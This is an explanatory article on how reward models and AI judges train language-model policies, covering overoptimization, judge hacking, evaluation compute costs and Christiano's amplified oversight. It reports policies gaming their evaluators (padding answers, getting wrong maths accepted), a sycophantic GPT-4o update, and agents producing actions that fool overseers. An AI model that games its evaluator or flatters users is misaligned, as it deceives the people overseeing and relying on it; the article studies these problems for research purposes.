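# The size and cost of evaluators relative to the AI policies they train

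## Policies, evaluators and overoptimization

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answer that scored well. The model being trained is called the *policy*. The *evaluator* produces the scores, and may be a human rater, a second neural network, or a program that compares the answer with a known solution. The policy learns what its developers want only through those scores, so if the evaluator makes mistakes that the policy can find, training also rewards answers that exploit them.

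Proposals for overseeing very capable AI systems tend to assume an evaluator stronger than the model it judges. But many developers train against reward models with no more parameters than the policy. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

### The training loop

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built an early and influential version of the loop in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train a model that writes short summaries of Reddit posts. Hired labellers picked the better of two summaries about 64,800 times. The team then trained a reward model, a second network the same size as the policy, to predict which summary a labeller would pick. The policy then wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The team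 could then collect fresh comparisons on the new policy's output and repeat the process.

The reward model is there because people are slow and expensive, and a training run needs far more scores than they could supply.

A common form of the update today is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers and the evaluator scores them all. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive adjusted scores more likely and those with negative ones less likely. For example, if four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the adjusted scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one of the two answers that scored 1 was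 actually wrong, it still gets +1, and the policy moves towards it as fast as towards the correct one.

### Kinds of evaluator

Human judgement, the usual starting point, is noisy. In the summarization project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

A *reward model* condenses such judgements into a single number. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a score r. They train it on pairs of answers, assuming that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point. Training raises the probability of the choices people made. Most reward models score the whole answer, but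 process reward models score each step of the reasoning.

An *AI judge* is a language model that gives its verdict as text. The simplest kind needs no extra training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) gave an off-the-shelf model a maths problem and a proposed solution, but not the reference answer, and asked whether the solution's final answer was correct. Wang then computed the reward from the model's relative preference for "Yes" over "No". Developers can also train a model specifically to judge, which makes it a *generative reward model*. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compare judges that answer directly with judges that reason in writing first. *JudgePanel* (2026) defines an AI judge as a model that writes a reasoning trace and then a verdict.

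When a task has a known right answer, an *answer checker* can simply compare a response with it, without using judgement. Checkers still make some errors. Wang inspected 300 answers that a judge had accepted and the checker had marked wrong, and found that the checker had misread 5.7% of them. But such errors are very different from a learned model's, and the main problem with checkers is that many tasks have no answer key.

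Experiments on evaluators distinguish the *proxy*, the imperfect evaluator that the policy trains against, from the *gold evaluator*, which the experimenter treats as the truth and never trains the policy against. Human raters would be the natural gold standard, but asking them at every stage of many training runs costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences. Researchers usually pick a gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that real human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and that the difference in size imitates this. The results of such experiments hold relative to the gold model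 rather than to human raters. Raychev and colleagues, whose gold evaluator is a learned model with 32 billion parameters, say that their main ranking depends on it and is not a general finding about quality as humans see it.

### Overoptimization and judge hacking

Answer length shows how a small flaw in the evaluator becomes a large one in the policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that readers who find a complex answer hard to assess may take its length as a sign of thoroughness. A reward model trained on their choices learns the same bias. To measure this, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then looked at the edits that also made the summary shorter. A separate group of humans preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

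A policy that trains against such a model may at first improve by writing more, since a fuller answer can be a better one. After that, it can keep collecting reward by padding. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a policy with 4 billion parameters, against a reward model twice its size, with 8 billion. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the policy's average answer grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, its answers doubled in length but its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. Both benchmarks rely on AI judges, so neither is a definitive measure of quality, and their disagreement suggests that whether answers count as too long depends on the evaluator.

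*Overoptimization* occurs when further training against the proxy raises the proxy's score while the gold score stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues measured this in summarization, with human labellers as the reference. A little optimization improved the summaries, but more made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that an overoptimized policy really has improved at the proxy, on new prompts as well as old, and that the problem is the proxy itself. His real-world example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, for which OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users as one of the rewards. The updated model endorsed nearly anything a user told it. Offline benchmarks and user tests had looked good, but OpenAI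 withdrew the update three days after release.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model of the same name, reports that generative reward models, judges that write in words, also favoured longer outputs whatever the quality of the reasoning. Testing and correcting the judges before training often failed to prevent the bias from appearing during training, so the team monitored for it and recalibrated the judge when it appeared.

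*Judge hacking* is a narrower term for when the policy learns to get wrong answers accepted by an AI judge. Wang gives an example from a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and a judge with 7 billion. The policy had to work out how many pictures three people drew in total. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted the answer with a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

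Such a run need not show the rise and fall of overoptimization. When Wang trained the same policy against a judge of 3 billion parameters, the share of its answers to unseen problems that the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90% in 150 steps, while the share that was correct went from 61% to 59%. Wang thinks the judge was prone to accept certain wrong answers from the start, and training steered the policy toward them. A control run supports this. With an answer checker as the evaluator and everything else unchanged, the policy's accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, so the training recipe could improve the policy. For a smaller policy of 0.5 billion parameters, neither evaluator produced a detectable gain, so its flat accuracy cannot be attributed to the judge. One run can show both overoptimization and judge hacking, because the first term describes how two score curves move apart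 and the second describes the judge accepting wrong answers.

### How far the policy has moved

To compare runs, researchers usually measure the amount of optimization by the *KL divergence* between the trained policy π and its starting point π₀. This is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over answers y drawn from the trained policy. It is zero if the policy has not changed, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. For example, if a policy that outputs only "yes" or "no" goes from 50% "yes" to 90% "yes", the KL divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

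Penalizing the same quantity during training can limit how far the policy moves. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] from every reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty. This kept the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and kept its summaries close to those the reward model was trained on.

For small changes to the policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that the reward rose roughly linearly with this square root. Gao and colleagues accordingly define d = √KL and state their results in terms of d.

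A policy can also be pushed towards an evaluator's taste with no training at all. In *best-of-n* sampling the policy writes n answers and the evaluator keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence then follows from n alone, at least approximately. Rank every possible answer by its score on a scale u from 0 to 1, so that a random answer is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n answers lands at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 before selection. The KL is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers, that is, log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives

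KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, the KL is 4.605 − 0.990 = 3.615 nats, and d is about 1.90. Raising n to 1,000 requires ten times as many answers but increases the KL only to 5.9 nats.

The derivation assumes that no answer comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound on the KL. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for example, the KL can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets. For long texts, the n samples are very unlikely to include a repeat, so the formula is nearly exact.

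Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, so equal d implies equal optimization pressure only when the method is the same.

### What it means for an evaluator to be stronger

The demand for a strong evaluator comes largely from proposals for *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent is trained to take the actions that its overseer would rate highly after careful thought, instead of pursuing a goal of its own. Nobody has to specify what a good future looks like, because the overseer only has to rate actions sensibly. But the agent's behavior then depends entirely on those ratings, and an agent that searches widely enough will find and take actions that look good to the overseer but aren't. This is why people want an overseer smarter than the process that generates the actions. One idea is an *amplified overseer*, an evaluator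 made stronger than the agent by combining many calls to it, or by giving it more thinking time or other tools.

"Smarter" can refer to *parameter count*, *compute spent on each judgement*, or *skill at the task*. Parameter count is the easiest to look up, and it gives a size ratio, the evaluator's parameters divided by the policy's. Compute depends on how the model is used, since a model that writes a page of reasoning before its verdict uses far more than the same model answering in one word. Skill at the task includes two different abilities, solving a problem and telling a right solution from a wrong one. Studies that report a "capability gap" between evaluator and policy do not all measure the same thing.

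These comparisons can disagree within a single experiment. In one of Wang's runs, a judge of 0.6 billion parameters scored the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, a size ratio of 0.39. The judge also needed little computation per judgement, since it only chose between "Yes" and "No" on solutions of up to 256 tokens. Yet it could solve 58.5% of the test problems itself, against the policy's 61%, a difference of five problems in 200. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it scored the correct one higher about 70% of the time, similar to the roughly 68% for another judge in the study with as many parameters as the policy. In the code-judging study *JURIST* (2026), a judge of 1.7 billion parameters likewise picked working programs more often than rival evaluators of 7 and 16 billion.

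An evaluator can exceed its policy in parameters, compute per judgement or skill, so the question of whether it must do so is ambiguous unless the measure is specified. A poor evaluator might also be exploitable by any policy, large or small, in which case its own quality would matter rather than how it compares with the policy. An experiment that fixes the policy and shrinks the evaluator cannot show which of the two matters, because the evaluator's absolute size and its size relative to the policy fall together.

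## What one evaluation costs, compared with the answer it judges

The cost of an evaluation grows with the evaluator's size and with the number of tokens it reads and writes. A small judge that reasons at length can therefore cost more than a large reward model that reads the answer once.

### Counting operations

Researchers usually measure this computation in floating-point operations, the individual multiplications and additions that a chip performs. A language model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to both policies and reward models. The rule holds for both reading and writing, as long as the model caches its intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them.

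Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, derives the factor for a single layer. The forward pass takes 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network, computing how the error depends on each layer's inputs (another 2N) and on its weights (2N more), for a total of 6N.

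Both rules omit part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the text. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives the full forward-pass compute per token as 2N + 2·(layers)·(tokens in context)·(attention width). For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and an attention width of 8,192, the second term adds about 1% at 1,200 tokens and 15% at 16,000. Using 2N alone is therefore accurate enough for short answers but gives a somewhat low estimate for long ones.

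Suppose the policy has Nₚ parameters and the evaluator Nₑ, the prompt has P tokens and the answer A. The costs are then roughly:

- writing the answer: 2Nₚ(P + A)
- updating the policy on it once: 6Nₚ(P + A)
- scoring it with a reward model: 2Nₑ(P + A)
- judging it k times, with R tokens of written reasoning each time: 2Nₑ·k(P + A + R)

The layer that turns a reward model's final state into a score adds only a few thousand operations for the whole text, so the third formula ignores it. Dividing the last formula by the first gives the cost of judging relative to writing:

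(Nₑ/Nₚ) × k(P + A + R)/(P + A).

The first factor is the size ratio. The second depends only on how the developer uses the judge and can easily outweigh the first.

### A worked example

For example, a policy with 70 billion parameters (70B) that reads a 200-token prompt and writes a 1,000-token answer uses 2 × 70 billion × 1,200, or 1.68 × 10¹⁴, operations. One update on the answer takes another 5.04 × 10¹⁴, for a total of 6.72 × 10¹⁴. The table compares several evaluators with these figures. The judges write 3,000 tokens of reasoning per vote, and each vote is a separate verdict on the same answer.

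| Evaluator | Operations | Share of the policy's total | Multiple of the cost of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model | 1.68 × 10¹³ | 2.5% | 0.1 |
| 70B reward model | 1.68 × 10¹⁴ | 25% | 1 |
| 7B judge, one vote | 5.88 × 10¹³ | 8.75% | 0.35 |
| 7B judge, eight votes | 4.70 × 10¹⁴ | 70% | 2.8 |
| 70B judge, eight votes | 4.70 × 10¹⁵ | 700% | 28 |

The 7B judge has a tenth of the policy's parameters, but judging an answer with eight votes takes 2.8 times as much computation as either writing the answer or scoring it with a reward model ten times the judge's size. With twelve votes, the judge would use more computation than writing the answer and updating the policy combined.

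These shares fall if the pipeline runs more models. *RLHFSpec* (2025) describes a loop with four models: the policy, the reward model, a critic that helps compute the update, and a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting policy, that is used to compute the KL penalty. Processing the answer with the reference model adds another 1.68 × 10¹⁴ operations, which lowers the eight-vote judge's share of the total from 70% to 56%.

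Estimates from an actual system show a similar gap. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compares two ways of checking 32 sampled answers to competition maths problems. An evaluator that gave only scores used 4.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, 2.0% of the number used to write the answers. One pass with an evaluator that wrote out its reasoning used 3.1 × 10¹⁶, over 50% more than writing the answers. The evaluators were used to choose among finished answers, not for training. They are also different models, so writing out the reasoning may not account for all of the roughly 76-fold gap between them.

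Some evaluators also run many times per answer. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) models step-by-step checking as L/g rounds of verification for a solution of L steps checked every g steps, so checking twice as often doubles the evaluator's compute. A judge also runs many times per answer when it uses a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, and checks each criterion in a separate call. The medical training runs in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) used 64 prompts per step, 8 answers per prompt and an average of 11.5 criteria per answer, which comes to 5,888 judge calls per update.

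It isn't clear how much repeated votes help. Taking the majority of three verdicts triples the cost of judging, but *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a single verdict differed from the majority only 1.27% of the time on average. Small inconsistencies add up, however, when a reward combines many verdicts. In a smaller sample, repeated verdicts agreed about 95% of the time, but only about 71% of pairs of answers with different scores kept the same order when the judge ran again. GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so extra votes may help more than the 1.27% figure suggests, though they can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

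### Time, caching and memory

Two evaluations with the same operation count can take very different amounts of time. A model can read all the tokens of a finished text in parallel, but it has to write tokens one at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical figures for a 70B policy but no measurement method. Writing a batch of answers takes 30 to 45 seconds, while the reference model reads the same answers in 4 to 6 seconds. By the 2N rule, both take about the same number of operations.

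Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, model the time a chip takes to add one token to every text it is generating. One part grows with the total length of the texts, because the chip has to read their caches. Another part is the time to load the model's weights from memory, which is constant, or the time to do the arithmetic, which grows with the number of texts, whichever is longer. With few texts, loading the weights takes the most time. For example, a 7B model at two bytes per parameter occupies 14 gigabytes. A chip that reads 3.5 terabytes per second needs 4 milliseconds to load it for each token, so 3,000 tokens of reasoning take at least 12 seconds.

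Generating eight votes in parallel might take little longer than generating one, because each time the hardware loads the model's weights, it uses them for all eight. Extra votes therefore mostly add computation, while longer reasoning also adds waiting time.

Caching can also reduce the operation count. The eight votes in the worked example all begin with the same 1,200 tokens, which the judge needs to process only once. This reduces the judge's computation from 2.8 to 2.1 times that of writing the answer. Two evaluators that share most of their layers can save computation in a similar way. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) considers two 7B reward models that differ only in the last 4 of their 28 layers. Running the first 24 layers once for both would reduce their combined computation from that of a 14B model to that of an 8B model. This is an estimate for a shared design, and the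 paper's own implementation ran the models separately.

For sparse models, N in the formulas should be the *active* parameters, because a mixture-of-experts model routes each token through only some of its parts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so it needs fewer operations per token than a dense 7B model, although all 30 billion still have to be in memory.

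Memory must therefore be counted separately, because it depends on the evaluator's total size. At two bytes per parameter, a 70B evaluator needs 140 gigabytes for its weights alone, while each GPU that Zhao and colleagues used holds 96. But an evaluator with frozen weights needs no memory for gradients and optimizer states, which training has to store for the policy.

The evaluator and policy can take turns on the same GPUs, but switching between them takes time. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, loading a model and preparing it to generate text took from about 1 second for a 1.5B model to about 9 seconds for a sparse 122B model. Keeping both models on the GPUs at once leaves little spare memory. In *RollPacker* (2025), a judge that shared GPUs with the policy had to keep at least half its weights in ordinary computer memory to handle answers of maximum length, and moving those weights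 to and from the GPUs took substantial time.

### Measured shares of training

When the evaluator needs little compute, generating the answers takes up most of a training run. *RLHFSpec* reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of the time in loops whose reward model makes a single forward pass. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it can take 70% of the computing resources when answers run up to 16,000 tokens. At the same limit, *History Rhymes* (2025) measured generation at 91% of the time for a maths model and 84% for a code model, which leaves at most 9% and 16% for evaluation and the update combined. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), computing the rewards took 0.003 hours over 150 steps, or about 0.07 seconds per step, which is too fast for a judge that generates text.

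Judges that generate text take a much larger share of step time. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* trained a 7B policy on one machine with eight GPUs and ran a dense 32B judge on a second machine. Each step took about 115 seconds: 40 for writing the answers, 60 for judging them and 15 for updating the policy. Judging took 52% of the time, even with the judge's extended reasoning mode switched off. *StageBreaker* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on video models in four set-ups with vision-language judges. Reward evaluation and policy training together took 63% to 75% of step time, but the combined figure doesn't show how much of that was judging.

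Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that judging can take as much hardware as writing. They limited answers to 15,000 tokens and judgements to 20,000, and tuned a fixed division of GPUs for the highest throughput on each of four pairs of policy and judge. The best division gave writing and judging equal numbers of GPUs for all four pairs, with 12 of 32 each in one pair and a quarter of the cluster each in the other three. In one pair, a dense 32B policy and the sparse 30B judge each got 16 of 64 GPUs, although the judge uses about a tenth as many parameters per token. These counts include reserved GPU capacity that sat idle. A system that moved GPUs between jobs as the load changed reached 1.5 to 1.95 times the throughput of the fixed division.

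### Which costs favour small evaluators

Saving computation is a fairly weak reason to use a small reward model if the model only reads. Whatever N is, a reward model as large as the policy uses a quarter as much computation as writing the answer and updating the policy combined (2N against 8N per token). Cutting it to a tenth of the policy's size saves most of that quarter. Saving memory is the stronger reason, because a large reward model takes up space on the GPUs for a job that keeps them busy only briefly.

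For a judge that writes out its reasoning, however, a larger parameter count increases the compute needed for every token in every vote. Developers can also reduce compute by shortening the reasoning or taking fewer votes. In the worked example, a 70B judge that answers in one word uses about a third as much compute as the 7B judge with eight long votes, so a tight compute budget doesn't by itself favour the smaller model.

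A smaller judge saves time only when the rest of the run is waiting for it. If a pipeline sends each answer to the judge as soon as the policy finishes it, judging can overlap with writing, and each step takes as long as the slower of the two plus the update. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* calculates that this would cut its step time from 115 seconds to 75. Replacing the dense 32B judge with the sparse 30B one reduced judging from 60 seconds to 18, and with overlap the step would take 55. A judge that took 40 seconds would give the same step time, so speeding up judging beyond that would free hardware but not shorten the run. The change of judge also lowered the trained policy's score on a health benchmark from 56.4 to 48.9. The paper calls this a slight degradation, but the loss is large relative to the starting score of 23.4.

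Using less compute to judge answers does not always produce a worse policy. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4B policy with each of two judges. One was an 8B model that wrote its verdicts. The other was a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the internal state of a frozen 1.7B model as input and returns a probability that the answer meets a criterion. The written verdicts took 24.98 hours of cumulative judge time, 10.7 times the probe's 2.33 hours, although the 8B model is only 4.7 times the size of the 1.7B model. The policy trained with the probe also scored higher, and the labels used to build the probe cost about $2.43. Yet the whole run took only 1.26 times as long with the 8B judge, because its calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training loop took the same work either way.

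Running judges in parallel saves time but takes more hardware. *RRC* (2026) ran eight copies of its judge on eight GPUs and overlapped their work with training, so the run took only slightly longer than the baseline. A team with a single GPU can't do this, but it can pay an outside service to run the judge. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes 26-hour runs in which one such service, Groq, did all the judging and left the local GPU free for the policy. Local memory then no longer limits the judge's size, and the main constraints are the provider's price and speed.

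## Why an amplified overseer costs more than its agent, and how that cost is reduced

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a training scheme in which the evaluator takes many times more computation to run than the agent it judges. The extra computation is meant to keep the evaluator more capable than the agent. Running such an evaluator on every action would multiply the cost of training, so the scheme also needs ways to use it sparingly.

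### Amplification and distillation

The scheme builds on approval-directed agents, which take the actions that their overseer would rate most highly. In Christiano's original example, a human, Hugh, oversees an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits how good the decisions are. If Arthur becomes the better chess player, it still won't play strong moves whose point Hugh can't see. An agent can therefore exceed human ability only if its overseer does too.

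*Capability amplification* is the step that improves the overseer. Christiano (2016), in *Capability Amplification*, defines it as using a policy A to build a better policy A⁺, typically by running A many times. Suppose A can't determine whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person can ask A how to measure solubility, then how much salt (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms) dissolve in a litre, and conclude that sugar is about six times more soluble. A⁺ is the whole arrangement, including the person, the calls to A and the time limit. In more elaborate versions, copies of A can start further copies, share an external memory and run programs on it.

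Christiano expects A⁺ to use "a huge amount of computation and time". For example, he supposes that A takes one second and A⁺ has a day, which is enough for 86,400 calls in sequence and more in parallel. If the overseer makes k calls to the agent per judgement, and each call takes about as much computation as one action, the judgement takes about k times as much. Longer or shorter calls change the multiple, as the per-token formulas show.

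*Distillation* makes the result fast again by training a new agent to reproduce what A⁺ does, or to score well in A⁺'s judgement, in a single call. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the loop as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where H is a human who takes part in every round. At first the agent is useless and H does nearly all the work. Later, H mostly coordinates copies of an agent that can do a good deal on its own.

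Without distillation, the number of calls would grow exponentially with depth. If A⁺ splits a question into k subquestions, and each of those is split the same way for d levels, the bottom level takes kᵈ calls. With k = 10 and d = 4, that is 10,000 calls for one answer. Distilling after each level replaces everything below a subquestion with one call to the new agent, so the overseer makes only 10 calls per answer in each round. If every round trains on the same number of answers, the four rounds together take 40 calls per final-round answer, instead of 10,000.

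Distillation saves compute, but each round can introduce errors that carry over into the next. The multiple k is relative to the current agent, so if each new agent is a larger network than the last, the overseer needs more compute even though the ratio stays the same.

### AlphaGo Zero as a working example

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, already trains in this way, and Christiano treats it as a proof of concept in *AlphaGo Zero and Capability Amplification* (2017). Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the chance of winning. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that each simulation reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. Earlier Go programs estimated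 a position's value by playing out random moves. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaGo Zero uses the network's estimate instead. Choosing a move by search therefore takes roughly 1,600 times as much compute as taking the network's first choice.

The search also provides the network's training target. If N(a) is the number of simulations that tried move a, the target probability for that move is proportional to N(a)^(1/τ), where τ controls how much the program explores. For example, if τ = 1 and three moves got 1,200, 300 and 100 simulations, their targets are 75%, 18.75% and 6.25%, whatever probabilities the network had first given them. The network learns to output these targets without searching, and the next search uses the improved network.

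In Christiano's terms, the network is A, the search is the amplification, and retraining the network is the distillation. Without distillation, a second round of improvement would require replacing every network call in the search with another full search, which would take 1,600², or 2.56 million, calls for one move.

The analogy between AlphaGo Zero and amplification is weaker on the source of improvement. A game of Go ends with a winner under fixed rules, and that result corrects the network's estimates. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that this keeps the network from drifting away from reality, and a reply agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general. When a person combines answers to several subquestions, there may be no outside result to show that the combination was wrong.

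### The case for a stronger overseer

An overseer that rates one action at a time can notice a mistake and correct it before it leads to others. Supporters of the approach therefore think an overseer only slightly smarter than the agent may be enough. Training could then begin with a human and a weak AI system and strengthen both together. MONA, a current method that David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses in an interview with Filan (2025), also focuses on single actions but does not depend on amplification. It trains each action against a human's judgment of whether it is good.

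The other reason for wanting a stronger overseer is to guard against actions that exploit its mistakes. Christiano's main hope is that the overseer is smarter than the agent and can see some of the reasoning behind an action. An overseer that can't see any of this reasoning must guard against every possible trick, because the agent needs only one that works. If the overseer can see what the agent is attempting, it can concentrate on that.

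Extra computation can make a Go program much stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the strength of KataGo, a later Go program, with different amounts of search. It uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to about ten wins for every loss. Without search, KataGo's network plays like a weak professional, with a rating of about 2,738. Searching with eight simulations per move adds roughly 325 points. With 512 simulations, the gain is roughly 1,762 points, and the program is rated over 600 points above the top human player. These estimates come partly from games between versions of KataGo and assume that the rating differences carry over to human opponents.

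The rating rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of simulations. Going from 8 to 512 simulations, which is six doublings, adds 1,437 points, or about 240 per doubling. If other kinds of oversight behaved the same way, an overseer's lead would grow slowly with its budget. Raising k from 100 to 200 would add as much to the lead as raising it from 50 to 100, but would take twice as much additional compute. Thinking longer about other tasks, such as evaluating a business plan, may not follow such a curve.

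### What the extra computation does not guarantee

A system can play well on average and still be easy to exploit. The paper that measured KataGo's gains from search also reports adversarial policies that beat superhuman Go programs. Such a policy is trained to find one opponent's weaknesses, much as a reinforcement learning agent is trained on one evaluator's scores. An overseer with superhuman average skill could have similar weaknesses.

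Comparing the overseer only with the agent may also understate what the overseer has to withstand. In a forum discussion of Christiano's proposal, one objector noted that the agent doesn't have to plan an attack on its overseer. Its reasoning on an unrelated subject may happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer, and training will reinforce that reasoning because it scored well. Watching for planned attacks wouldn't reveal this. The overseer therefore has to judge correctly across millions of training attempts, which is harder than outthinking the agent on a single action. A respondent thought the training process would be much less intelligent than the model it produced, so most of the dangerous attacks would come from the model. But even a simple process that tries enough actions will find some that the overseer misjudges.

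Sometimes the overseer lacks information that no amount of thinking can replace. Suppose an agent is asked to paint an original picture but copies one it saw in training. An overseer that has never seen the source may give the copy full marks, however long it studies the picture. It can easily detect the copying if it can check which pictures the agent consulted, but the source may exist only in the agent's weights. Christiano calls this problem *informed oversight*, and the argument for a slightly smarter overseer assumes a solution to it.

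Amplification also has limits, which Christiano calls *obstructions*. One of his examples is a person whose brain encodes a random function on strings of bits. The only way to compute the function is to read the person a string at one bit per second and have them report the value. A process that lasts N seconds can't learn the value for any string longer than N bits, no matter how many computers it uses.

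A more realistic case is a textbook on general relativity written by people who have never learned calculus and who each work for one day. Perhaps none of them could learn the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people, who together would still have to write correct sentences. Christiano thought this sounded hard. The example suggests that some tasks need a more knowledgeable overseer and can't be done by adding copies of an ignorant one.

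More computation could also change what the overseer cares about. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* lists three assumptions on which the method depends. One is that amplification robustly preserves alignment, and another is that at least some human experts can keep applying amplification to reach arbitrarily high ability. Amplification requires these assumptions, but approval by itself does not. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* expresses doubt that any of the algorithms proposed for amplification and distillation would work very well, but still finds some merit in the idea of approval-directed agents.

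### A test on toy problems

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested whether the loop could learn at all without an outside reward. The five tasks had exact answers. One was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. Another was to find where a number x ends up after applying a permutation σ up to 64 times, where σ is a rule that sends each number from 1 to 64 to a different number in that range. Such a question can be split into easier ones. For example, to find where x ends up after ten applications, one can find where it is after five, call that y, and then find where y is after five more.

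The training loop ran four processes in parallel. In the first, an expert answered sampled questions by asking the agent k subquestions and combining the answers. The second trained a separate network to predict the expert's choices of subquestions and final answers. In the third, this network took the expert's place and answered many more questions with the agent's help. The fourth trained the agent to give those answers directly. The agent began by answering at random, so it first learned the questions that needed no subanswers, then learned harder ones as it improved.

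The agent learned nearly as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to generate its own targets. That increase is much smaller than a factor of k. One reason may be that the system processed each problem's data once and reused the result for every subquestion, which made training about ten times faster. The saving in expert effort was even larger, since the expert provided only tens of thousands of decompositions, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

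These results show that an agent can follow a target that moves as the agent itself improves, but they provide little evidence about oversight of realistic work. The expert was a hand-written program, so the experiment couldn't test whether people can split up messy questions. The agent also learned by imitation, without searching for answers that the amplified system would score highly, so it had no incentive to exploit that system's mistakes. Such mistakes would matter when training a reward function on the amplified system's judgements and then optimizing against it, as Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to do.

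### Imitating the overseer or seeking its approval

The amplified overseer can answer questions itself, so training the agent to imitate it seems safer. A participant in the forum discussion asked Christiano what reinforcement learning would add. People normally use it when no one can demonstrate the task, when judging takes less work than demonstrating, or when they want the agent to outperform the demonstrator. None of these reasons seemed to apply to an overseer that already performs at the level the agent should reach.

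Imitation works poorly when the overseer becomes more capable than any network of the agent's kind could be. The agent can't reproduce everything the overseer does, and its closest copy may be bad. For example, a copy of a long plan could match almost every step but omit the one that made the plan safe. According to one participant's summary of an email discussion, Christiano considered this a big problem for imitation unless developers had a sophisticated measure of closeness. The participant suggested that the overseer could simplify its behavior, as a teacher does for a child. It would raise the difficulty until the agent stopped learning, then lower it.

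If that works, the agent's size limits how much overseer computation is useful when the agent learns by imitation, because calls that improve the overseer's answers beyond what the agent can learn are wasted. Training for approval avoids this limit, because a small agent only has to find the best action it is capable of, and a very strong overseer can still judge that action. But the agent is then trained to maximize the overseer's scores, which pushes it to exploit any errors in them.

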